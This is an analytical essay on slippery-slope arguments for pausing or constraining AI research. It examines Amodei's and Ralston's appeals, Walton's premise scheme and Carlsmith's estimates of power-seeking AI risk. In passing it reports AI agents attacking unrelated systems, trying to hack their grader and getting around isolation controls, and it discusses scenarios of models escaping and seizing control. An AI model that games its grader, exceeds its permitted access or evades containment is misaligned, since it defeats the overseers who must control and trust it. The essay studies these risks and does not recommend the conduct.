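# Slippery-slope arguments for halting or constraining AI research: their logic, their evidence and how to test them

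## What a slippery-slope argument is and how it entered the debate on AI research

A slippery-slope argument is an argument against a first step on the ground that it will lead, through further steps, to an unacceptable outcome. People have long made such arguments about euthanasia, gun registration, drug laws and free speech, and the step they oppose often looks harmless or even attractive on its own. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies have made them about artificial intelligence, usually to argue for stopping or slowing AI research before it is too late. Opponents of such measures also make slippery-slope arguments, warning that a temporary pause would lead to a permanent ban or to mass surveillance.

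Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave a short example. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and he was writing about AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI: "Left unchecked, it could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The first step here is letting AI systems do AI research. Few people would object to a program that finds bugs in another program's code. The feared outcome is AI that nobody understands or controls. A driver connects the two, a driver being anything that makes the next step more likely once people have taken the previous one. In this case each generation of AI is better at building its successor, so developers have more reason to hand over more of the work. Take the driver away and the warning collapses, because a bug-finding program threatens nobody by itself. (Amodei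 also hedged. He wrote "could", and "left unchecked" implies that people can still check it.)

### Slopes and ordinary bad consequences

Not every warning about consequences is a slippery-slope argument. The psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, illustrated the difference with two arguments against legalising cannabis. One is that legalisation would cause more chronic lung disease. The other is that it would soften attitudes to harder drugs until heroin became legal too. The lung-disease argument needs no further political decision, because the harm comes from people smoking more. The heroin argument depends on a later legislature doing something that today's legislature would refuse to do, and on the cannabis law making that more likely. Medical data can largely settle the claim about lung disease, but the claim about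 heroin is much harder to check because it is a forecast of what other people will decide.

Scholars disagree about how much the definition should include. An earlier paper, *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), listed four components: a proposal, an undesirable outcome, a belief that accepting the proposal will lead people to re-evaluate the outcome, and rejection of the proposal because of that belief. This definition fits arguments about heroin well but fits those about AI badly, because Amodei does not predict that people will come to welcome a loss of control.

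The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has a looser definition, which the argumentation theorist Walton (2015) discusses in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*. Volokh requires only that a decision you might like materially raises the probability that others will make a decision you oppose. Walton thought this left out what makes the slope slippery, so he added a grey zone, a stretch in which control is lost at a point nobody can locate in advance. Warnings about AI need something like this grey zone because, although developers decide to build each new model, nobody decides to lose control at the end of the chain.

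### Predictions and principles

Jefferson's survey, *Slippery Slope Arguments*, divides these arguments into empirical and logical ones. An empirical slippery-slope argument is a prediction that if we do A, B will eventually follow. A logical one concerns what accepting A commits us to, whatever anyone goes on to do. John Keown makes a logical slippery-slope argument against voluntary euthanasia. He argues that a doctor who agrees to a patient's request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing patients who are unable to ask.

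If A and B are alike in every respect that matters, a logical argument of this type can be used either to reject A because B is wrong or to accept B because A is fine. Jefferson's example of the second use comes from the debate on human enhancement. The argument is that we already try to improve thinking through better teaching and small classes, so it should also be acceptable to use methods that act directly on the brain.

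Another version of the argument involves a series of cases that differ by tiny increments. Its premise is that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, and its conclusion is that the first and last cases don't either. Philosophers widely regard this inference as invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but it doesn't follow that a limit of 90 would too.

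Amodei's warning is empirical. A logical counterpart might be that a company that lets AI write the code for training a new model has no principled reason to stop AI from choosing what the model should be trained to do. Someone could reject that argument, since writing code and choosing goals differ in fairly obvious ways, and still expect the first step to lead to the second, because people may not act on a distinction they could easily draw. Jefferson makes the general point that, for an empirical argument, it is enough that people will perceive the cases as similar. Pointing out a clear difference between the first step and the feared outcome therefore defeats a logical argument, but rebutting an empirical one also requires showing that people will act on the difference.

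### Why textbooks called it a fallacy

Alfred Sidgwick described the slippery-slope argument in 1910 as the "thin edge of the wedge" objection, the earliest description in a book on informal logic that Walton knows of. Monroe Beardsley's 1966 textbook classed it as an informal fallacy, and that became the standard treatment, although by the 1975 edition Beardsley conceded that some slippery-slope arguments are good. Walton searched Google's database of books for the phrase "slippery slope fallacy" and found no occurrence in 1960, a slight rise by 1980 and then a tenfold increase that peaked in the 1990s.

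The reputation of slippery-slope arguments as fallacies is understandable, because many of them jump from the first step to the disaster in a single sentence, as in the claim that if gay couples may marry, people will want to marry their pets. Such arguments include no intermediate steps to examine and no explanation of what would drive people from one step to the next. Their fault is missing evidence, which an arguer can sometimes supply. Corner and colleagues use probability to make this point. They treat a fallacy as a weak inductive argument and see no reason why every argument of a given form should be equally weak.

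They tested whether people treat slopes this way. Sixty psychology undergraduates at Cardiff University each read four short arguments, on topics that ranged from voluntary euthanasia to ending postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs, and rated how convincing they were from 0 to 10. The researchers varied how plausible the route to the bad outcome was and how bad the outcome would be. Both affected the ratings, which were highest for likely, very bad outcomes and lowest for unlikely, milder ones. Distinguishing between slopes in this way is right according to decision theory, since even an improbable outcome can be worth avoiding if it is catastrophic enough. The experiment did not test whether any of the slopes was real.

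Characteristics of the person making a slippery-slope argument also seem to influence how people evaluate it, according to work by Haigh and colleagues cited in *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025). This is relevant when the speaker runs an AI company, or a government that is competing with one.

*Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) noted that several philosophers had "taken a kinder view" of slippery-slope arguments, often citing historical examples of gradual change. Jefferson concludes that the arguments vary too much for any general verdict and have to be judged case by case. Walton observes, however, that calling something a slippery-slope argument tends to put its author on the defensive, as if the label were already a refutation.

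### What there is to halt or constrain

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Building one starts with pretraining, a long and expensive phase in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers then train it further to be useful and to behave as they intend. Giving a system the goals and behaviour its makers intend is called alignment, and current methods are imperfect. Frontier models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

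One of those tasks is AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, and that this was the main reason. Many people who worry about the process expect it to end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. (There is an annoying complication. An executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in general, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A federal document about "SI" may therefore concern quite ordinary software.)

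Halting research can mean a pause, which is temporary, or a ban, which has no end date. Constraining it means anything milder, such as compulsory tests, outside inspectors or pacing, which is a deliberate limit on the speed of development. These categories are not always distinct in practice. Late in 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called that a pause, while Amodei, in the passage quoted there, called it a delay. Both words are reasonable for one company postponing one activity. But a six-week delay at Anthropic and a worldwide stop to AI development need quite different arguments, and someone who opposes "a pause" may be happy with the delay.

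### The public calls, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The laboratories did not stop. (Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to have learned much from them in the extra months.)

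In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The 2023 letter would have stopped developers near the top of the slope, at the next training run, whereas the 2025 statement sought to prohibit the outcome at the bottom and did not specify where along the way they should stop.

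Then, in September 2026, the heads of the companies joined in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Besides recursive self-improvement he gave a second reason, an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

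1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
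3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

He said explicitly that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call for a slowdown.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases. Some employees of AI companies supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements against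 superintelligence, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Amodei then changed his position on a full pause, or at least complicated it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On 6 December he wrote that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it" (quoted in The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

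The two statements conflict less than they appear to. He still thought such a pause very unlikely, which roughly matches his earlier "infeasible". He had called a pause "undesirable" partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that reason doesn't apply to a pause that verifiably binds China. His other reasons (the benefits of AI, and his belief that safe AI is possible) remain, and presumably he thinks the time gained outweighs them. He estimated that a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, and he opposed any pause by the United States alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

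### The opposition

President Donald Trump dismissed the September calls within a day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). This is a plain argument from bad consequences, namely that slowing down would let China catch up. At the end of September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although Amodei credits his administration with steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

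Criticism also came from people who want more than pacing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international deal.

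Beijing objected to Amodei's motives. He had asked for cooperation with China and, in the same essay, for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. China's commerce ministry took this as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The "Cold War" wording, which some headlines attributed to Beijing as a whole, came from a commentary in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as translated in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A self-interested warning may still be correct, so these objections don't refute the claim that recursive self-improvement leads to a loss of control. They do count against Amodei's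 third step, which needs Chinese cooperation.

The official tone was milder in December. Asked about Amodei's conditional support for a pause, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and better measures to stop AI "from getting out of control", The News International reported. AI getting out of control is close to the outcome Amodei fears, and the proposed remedy is global regulation.

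## The argument for stopping AI research, premise by premise

Amodei's warning fits into one sentence, and most warnings about AI research are nearly as short. Checking one means working out what else must be true for its conclusion to follow. Walton's scheme for doing this is built around the grey zone and the loss of control inside it.

### Walton's six premises

Walton imagines an agent, who may be one person or a group, and a critic who advises the agent against a first step. The critic's argument has six premises:

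1. Initial premise: the agent is considering the first step.
2. Sequential premise: the first step would lead to a second, the second to a third, and so on to a last one.
3. Indeterminacy premise: part of the sequence is a grey zone, and nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends.
4. Control premise: the agent can still stop until some unknown point in the grey zone.
5. Loss-of-control premise: after that point the agent can no longer stop, and carries on to the last step.
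6. Catastrophic-outcome premise: the last step is a catastrophe, which the agent should avoid if possible.

The conclusion is that the agent should not take the first step. Drivers are additional premises that support one of the six, usually the sequential premise or the loss-of-control premise.

In Walton's example, a father advises his daughter Alice not to try heroin after a fellow student offers her a free sample. At first Alice could stop whenever she liked. But the drug gives immediate pleasure, which makes a second dose likely (a driver for the sequential premise). Some people become addicted very easily while others control their use for a long time, so Alice can't know in advance after which dose she will be unable to stop. Once her body depends on the drug, withdrawal symptoms keep her taking it (a driver for the loss-of-control premise), and she may end up losing her family, her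 health or her life.

Alice's obvious reply is that she will try it once and then stop. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this type of reply the automaton objection, because the person making it accuses the critic of treating future decision-makers as automata who cannot resist doing the wrong thing. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, raises a similar objection to Walton's scheme. If Alice keeps control at first, the first dose need not lead to a second, and it is unclear why she should refuse the first.

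In the heroin example, Alice can stop after one dose, but the pleasure of the drug is a reason to expect that she won't. If heroin were unpleasant, the control premise would defeat Bob's argument, because Alice could stop and would want to. A slippery-slope warning about AI must therefore identify something that will keep developers going while they are still free to stop.

Hinton also doubts that the heroin case is a slippery slope. He sees it as a chain of cause and effect, the same kind as when pollution in a river kills the wildlife and then endangers people. He would reserve the term for arguments in which accepting the first step means giving up a principle that people need to resist the later ones. Few warnings about AI would meet that definition. But renaming them wouldn't make them easier to prove, because Hinton says a chain of consequences needs empirical evidence too.

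### What to do about missing premises

An argument that goes directly from the first step to the disaster leaves out most of Walton's premises. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, to avoid some serious inherited diseases. Opponents called this the first step toward designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others.

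Walton thought that both sides had a point and that the exchange was a stalemate, because nobody had described what would happen in between. In his view, the opponents had to fill the gap, and their argument failed until they did. He also warned against filling it for them, because a reader who supplies a missing premise and then refutes it may have refuted something the arguer never believed.

### Ralston's plea

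Geoff Ralston, a technology investor and former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, published a much fuller argument on 18 November 2026. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks everyone building frontier AI to stop, and gives recursive self-improvement as the main reason. If the first step is the one that Ralston himself calls "this step", the chain runs as follows:

1. Developers create AI that rapidly improves itself.
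2. This leads to models so powerful that people can no longer understand, test or control them.
3. Developers run these models anyway, or fail to keep them isolated. (Unstated as a step, though Ralston mentions that current models have already got around controls meant to isolate them.)
4. At least one of the models tries to take control. (Unstated.)
5. It succeeds, and people cannot take control back.
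6. Humans are permanently in the position that chimpanzees now have relative to us, or they are extinct.

The table compares the plea with Walton's scheme.

| Premise | What Ralston offers | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Researchers are working on AI that rapidly improves itself | Yes |
| Sequential | The chain above | Except steps 3 and 4 |
| Indeterminacy | Only a warning to stop "before it is too late" | No |
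| Control | Individual researchers can walk away | In part |
| Loss of control | Once lost, control may never return | Yes |
| Catastrophic outcome | Permanent inferiority or extinction | Yes |
| Drivers | Self-improvement, the speed of AI and its ability to copy itself, the race between developers | Yes, though not as reasons why developers will fail to stop |

Step 4 is the largest gap. Ralston argues that nobody knows how to align models reliably, so nobody can know for sure how they will act. That is a reason to think that a model might try to take control, but it is equally a reason to think that it might not. A defender of the plea could add that control over computers and money is useful for almost any goal, so that models with very different goals would all have some reason to seek it. This would strengthen the argument a good deal, but it would be the defender's premise and would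 need its own evidence. (A later section covers the evidence that developers can lose control of their systems.)

The missing indeterminacy premise is easier to supply. Ralston expects people to lose the ability to test their models, and developers who cannot test a model may not know whether they still control it. The grey zone would then begin somewhere in step 2, while the models still appear to do what people ask, and end by step 5. However, the plea does not rule out an early warning sign, and a reliable one would shrink the grey zone considerably.

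The control premise has a different problem: Walton's scheme follows one agent, but Ralston's plea concerns many. Alice decides for herself whether to take another dose, whereas an AI researcher can resign, as Ralston urges, but cannot make a rival company stop. Ralston partly concedes this when he writes that progress must be made on a verifiable agreement with China. His argument requires that developers can stop together now, and he gives no evidence for that. The race between developers may keep them going while each is still free to stop, much as pleasure keeps Alice taking doses. Ralston treats the race as a bad excuse for continuing, but it also belongs among his premises, because without it a reader can reply that developers will simply stop when the danger becomes obvious.

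Ralston's chain also ends differently from Walton's model. Walton's agent loses control and then has to keep taking steps. An addict, for example, still takes each dose, so a doctor or a locked door can sometimes interrupt the sequence. In Ralston's chain, the developers don't have to do anything more after they lose control, because the AI acts without them. If the loss-of-control premise is true, losing control is therefore more severe here than in the heroin case.

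Ralston admits that nobody knows for sure whether the models will take control, and he relies heavily on the size of the danger. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, calls this type of argument an "apocalyptic slippery slope", a term he takes from Wibren van der Burg. In these arguments, the outcome is so terrible that the mere risk of it supposedly rules out the first step. LaFollette objects that any action could be said to risk a catastrophe. Nobody would stop educating the poor because it might lead to a nuclear meltdown, since there is no evidence of a connection. He adds that refusing a step has consequences too, and that giving up nuclear power could leave a country dependent on fossil fuels.

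Ralston's argument is stronger than LaFollette's absurd example because he describes a possible connection and cites incidents in which models got around controls and attacked outside systems. He also considers the downsides of stopping, and thinks that specialised AI could still save lives and that the economy has only begun to use existing models. Whether the downsides are worth accepting depends on how likely the chain is and how much of that risk a stop would remove, which the next section covers.

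### When the next system is itself the danger

Some warnings about AI are not slippery-slope arguments because the harm could follow without any further decision, as in the warning about cannabis and lung disease. LaFollette gives the example of a man who sets off explosives on top of a Swiss mountain and kills the villagers below in an avalanche. Putting a month-long timer on the explosives would not turn this into a slippery slope. LaFollette quotes the legal scholar Eric Lode, who wrote that such chains of events are "more reminiscent of a cliff or a wall" than of a slope.

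Some warn that the next frontier model may be capable enough to escape during training and seize control by itself. This is a cliff rather than a slippery slope, because a single decision could lead to disaster without a series of small concessions in a grey zone. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also describes a cliff.

Cliff warnings and slope warnings call for different replies. "We will stop at the next step" is a reasonable reply to a slope warning if the speaker can show that people really would stop, but it is useless against a cliff warning. Evidence that the next model is too weak to escape, or that its developers can contain it, largely answers a cliff warning. It does very little to answer a slope warning, because the trouble there is supposed to come several models later.

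Ralston makes both kinds of argument. His slippery-slope argument is that self-improvement leads by stages to uncontrollable models, but he also writes that finishing first is of little benefit "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". The two are compatible, since competition could push developers down a slope that ends in a drop. But a defender has to say which argument a given piece of evidence supports. A current model that breaks out of its test environment is direct evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that companies will let AI take over their research.

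LaFollette thinks that people use slippery-slope arguments only when they lack the evidence for a plain causal argument. That seems too harsh for arguments about AI. Several links in Ralston's chain depend on what companies and governments will decide, and evidence about their incentives and past behaviour bears on those links. LaFollette might answer that such evidence supports a good generalisation about companies, so nobody needs to mention a slope. That may be right, but the reader would still have to check each link.

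### A first step that moves

Ralston opens by asking everyone who builds frontier AI to stop. The reason he then gives concerns self-improving AI. He later proposes pausing "the most dangerous work" and asks people not to create general superintelligence. Near the end, he tells researchers to walk away from both "building advanced AI" and attempts at recursive self-improvement. He doesn't object to specialised systems such as self-driving cars or AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

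These are different requests. A company could train a more capable general-purpose model but leave all its AI research to humans. It would be ignoring the plea to stop building frontier AI without taking the step that Ralston's main reason is about. To condemn this company, Ralston also needs the premise that companies with better frontier models will sooner or later use them to build the next ones. That is plausible, given Amodei's account of how AI has been speeding up its own development, but it adds a step to the start of the chain, and so another point where people might stop.

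If the first step is creating superintelligence, Ralston's argument is hardly a slippery slope, because superintelligence by definition outclasses humans, which is the situation he fears. The argument would then depend almost entirely on the chimpanzee comparison.

If AI systems already do a good part of AI research, then developers have taken the first step in its weakest sense. Ralston writes of "taking this step" as something for the future, so he presumably means AI that improves itself rapidly and with little human help. Unless he says how much help counts as little, a company and its critics can honestly disagree about whether the company has taken the step.

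Other campaigners have been more consistent about their target. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly on 24 September, has a headline that urges "limiting recursive self-improvement". Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, asked for much the same on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. On the day of Ralston's plea the institute also published a statement against one company in particular, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). All three name the same step in their headlines. (To limit something is not to stop it, though, and anyone who asks for a limit still has to say where it should be.)

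The institute's target has changed since its 2023 letter and its 2025 statement, but this is not the same fault, because each document's request can be defended separately. Ralston uses an argument about self-improving AI to support a request that covers all advanced AI. The simplest repair would be to ask developers to stop the work the argument covers. Anyone who wants the wider stop should add the missing premise and argue for it.

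### Hidden objections to the first step

People who predict that a step will lead to disaster sometimes dislike the step for other reasons. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes the puzzle that led the philosopher Govert den Hartogh to suspect this. Some slippery-slope arguments predict that we will lose the ability to tell an acceptable practice from a terrible one, but it is unclear why we would stop seeing a difference that we see clearly now. Den Hartogh and LaFollette both suggest that people who make this prediction may already think there is something wrong with the acceptable practice, in which case their argument assumes what it is supposed to establish.

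LaFollette noticed that slippery-slope arguments mostly persuade people who already oppose the first step. Such people are less likely to notice that the evidence for the later steps is missing. As a contrast, he imagines warning parents that going out to dinner without their children will lead to greater extravagances, until they mortgage the children's education to pay for a five-star cruise around the world. Nobody would take this warning seriously, because most parents see nothing wrong with going out to dinner.

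He also suggests that someone who opposes a step only because of where it leads should show it by regretting having to give the step up and by disliking it less than something wrong in itself. Ralston fits this description fairly well. He believes advanced AI will save lives, is optimistic about its possibilities, and wants a pause partly to find out under what conditions the work could safely continue. Someone who would oppose AI research even if it were perfectly safe, say because of lost jobs or the use of copyrighted books, would have no reason to want such conditions.

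Still, one sentence in the plea is an objection to the first step itself: "Humanity's future is not yours to gamble with." The complaint is that a few companies are risking everyone's lives and have no right to. It would be fair even if the gamble paid off, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Ralston states this complaint openly but doesn't separate it from the prediction of disaster, and the two need different answers. Showing that disaster is unlikely would weaken the prediction, but it wouldn't establish that a company may impose even a small risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it.

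Jefferson concludes that arguers who object to the first step should be intellectually honest and say so openly. The slippery slope then becomes an additional argument rather than their whole case. For AI, this would mean saying that the companies lack the right to take the risk, or that the technology is unfair to workers, and defending that claim separately. It would also help to say whether they would still demand a stop if there were good safeguards against sliding further, because if they would, there is no point in debating the safeguards.

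Finding a hidden objection or a selfish motive behind the prediction doesn't refute it. LaFollette's observation also applies to the other side: people who enjoy building AI, or profit from it, may dismiss a warning because they like the first step, much like the parents on their way to dinner. Den Hartogh's puzzle hardly applies to Ralston's chain, which doesn't require anyone to forget that a loss of control is bad.

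### What if later people approve of the outcome?

In 1846 a prominent American preacher argued against freeing enslaved people. He warned that if they were free, a Black man might become governor, and others might become legislators and judges. LaFollette cites this as one of many slippery-slope arguments used to defend injustice. The preacher's prediction was sensible, but he was wrong to believe that the outcome would be terrible.

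The philosopher Thomas Douglas developed an objection that would catch such mistakes. As Jefferson summarises it, the more likely the predicted development is, the less likely the outcome is to be really bad. If later people would choose the outcome, they probably believe it is right. They will probably know more than we do, because they will have lived with the first step and heard more of the arguments. Their belief is therefore some evidence that the outcome is acceptable and that we have less reason to prevent it.

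This objection fails in two kinds of case. In one, we are so sure the outcome is bad that later approval could not change our minds. In the other, the first step corrupts people's judgement. For example, a smoker's decision to have another cigarette is poor evidence that smoking is a good idea, because the earlier cigarettes helped produce that decision. Jefferson adds that the objection also fails when the arguer fears that people with different values will get their way.

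It has almost no force against a warning of extinction. Nobody in Ralston's chain chooses extinction. It happens because people have lost the power to choose, and nobody is left afterwards whose approval could count as evidence. If AI systems that we could not align replaced us and were pleased with the result, their satisfaction would show only that they had got what they wanted.

Loss of human power is a harder case because survivors could judge the outcome for themselves. If an AI seized power and people resented it, Douglas's objection would not reassure us. If the survivors instead lived well and said they were content, their opinion would carry some weight, since they would know things about life under AI that we don't. However, an AI with that much power could also control what they learned and perhaps what they wanted, which is a kind of corruption, as with the smoker. Their continued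 obedience would not show much either if they were unable to withdraw it. Ralston calls it "unthinkable" to put ourselves in the chimpanzees' position, and most people would probably agree. But that judgment reflects how bad the outcome seems to us now, which is what Douglas questions.

His objection applies best when people hand decisions to AI willingly. They might let AI make medical decisions, then economic ones, then political ones, each time because the previous handover had worked well. A critic who predicts this and calls it a catastrophe has to explain why well-informed people with years of experience would be mistaken.

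The critic can offer some good explanations. People may hand over decisions because their rivals are doing so, in which case the choice reveals little about whether they think it right. They may have got most of their advice from the AI. Experience could also mislead them, if a system behaves well while people can correct it but differently once they cannot. Douglas's objection assumes that later people will be better informed than we are, but in step 2 of Ralston's chain people no longer understand their most capable systems, so on this subject they might be worse informed.

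None of these explanations is true of every possible handover. If people understood the systems, had independent advice, could have refused without being ruined by competitors and could still take their decisions back, their approval would be evidence that the handover was acceptable. A critic could still object that human self-government is valuable whatever people come to think of it. That objection is to the outcome itself, and a prediction about how people will slide towards the outcome is no substitute for it.

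## How likely the chain is and how much the first step adds

If developers take the first step in Ralston's chain and build AI that rapidly improves itself, five more steps must follow before humans are permanently inferior or extinct. The disaster could be unlikely even if each of those five steps is fairly likely.

### Multiplying the steps

To find the probability that every step in a chain happens, multiply the probabilities of the steps, taking each one on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps:

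P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Longer chains have more probabilities to multiply. If Ralston's five remaining steps have a probability of 0.9 each, the whole chain has a probability of 0.59. At 0.8 each it is 0.33, and at 0.5 each it is 0.03. So someone who gives every step a probability of 0.8 should think the disaster probably won't happen.

It is easy to forget that each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In Ralston's chain, the probability that an AI seizes control from humanity has to be estimated for an AI that is already too powerful for people to understand, is running without effective isolation and is trying to take over. Many people would call a takeover very unlikely if asked without that context, but that answers a different question. Similarly, once people cannot take control back, their permanent inferiority is close to certain.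 Someone who gives that last step 0.8 out of general caution lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.33 for no good reason.

Steps can also share a cause. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of the five steps has a probability of 0.9 if they are careless and 0.1 if they are careful. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five together gives about 0.03. The correct probability for the whole chain is about 0.30, because there is a 0.5 chance that the companies are careless, in which case the chain has a probability of 0.59. Multiplying the overall probabilities ignores the fact that each step that happens is evidence of carelessness. After the first step, the probability of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the probability of each later step soon approaches 0.9.

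Finally, a chain is only one route to its outcome. For example, people might build an uncontrollable model without any help from AI. If that route has an independent probability of 0.2, the probability of reaching the outcome by at least one route is 1 − (0.67 × 0.8), or 0.46. But adding routes can overcorrect. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each of many routes produces a large overestimate of the total. Few people can tell a 5% route from a 1% route, yet ten independent routes give a total of 40% at 5% each and just under 10% at 1% each.

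### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this kind of calculation at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future can go. He was not arguing against any first step, so his chain is not part of a slippery-slope argument. Two years later the forecasting company Good Judgment put his premises to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and Carlsmith (2023) published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

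| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
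| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters expected people to build dangerous systems and then cope with them, so they were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the chain and far less worried about the second.

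Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

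### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not make estimates this way at all. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and described three errors that tend to cause it. When people judge the later stages, they don't adjust enough for the earlier ones having been passed. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. They also prefer moderate-sounding probabilities, so anyone can push an estimate towards zero by listing more stages.

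These are real errors, but the multiplication rule is a theorem, and Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers people put into it. Kaufman (2016) made roughly this defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky attacked his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional and that he saw only one main route to success. He admitted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and then judge the next step as a surprised person would. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. However, a business can measure those rates, while nobody can measure Carlsmith's, and I think that difference would worry a statistician.

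Did the fallacy affect Carlsmith's estimate? Nate Soares thought so.

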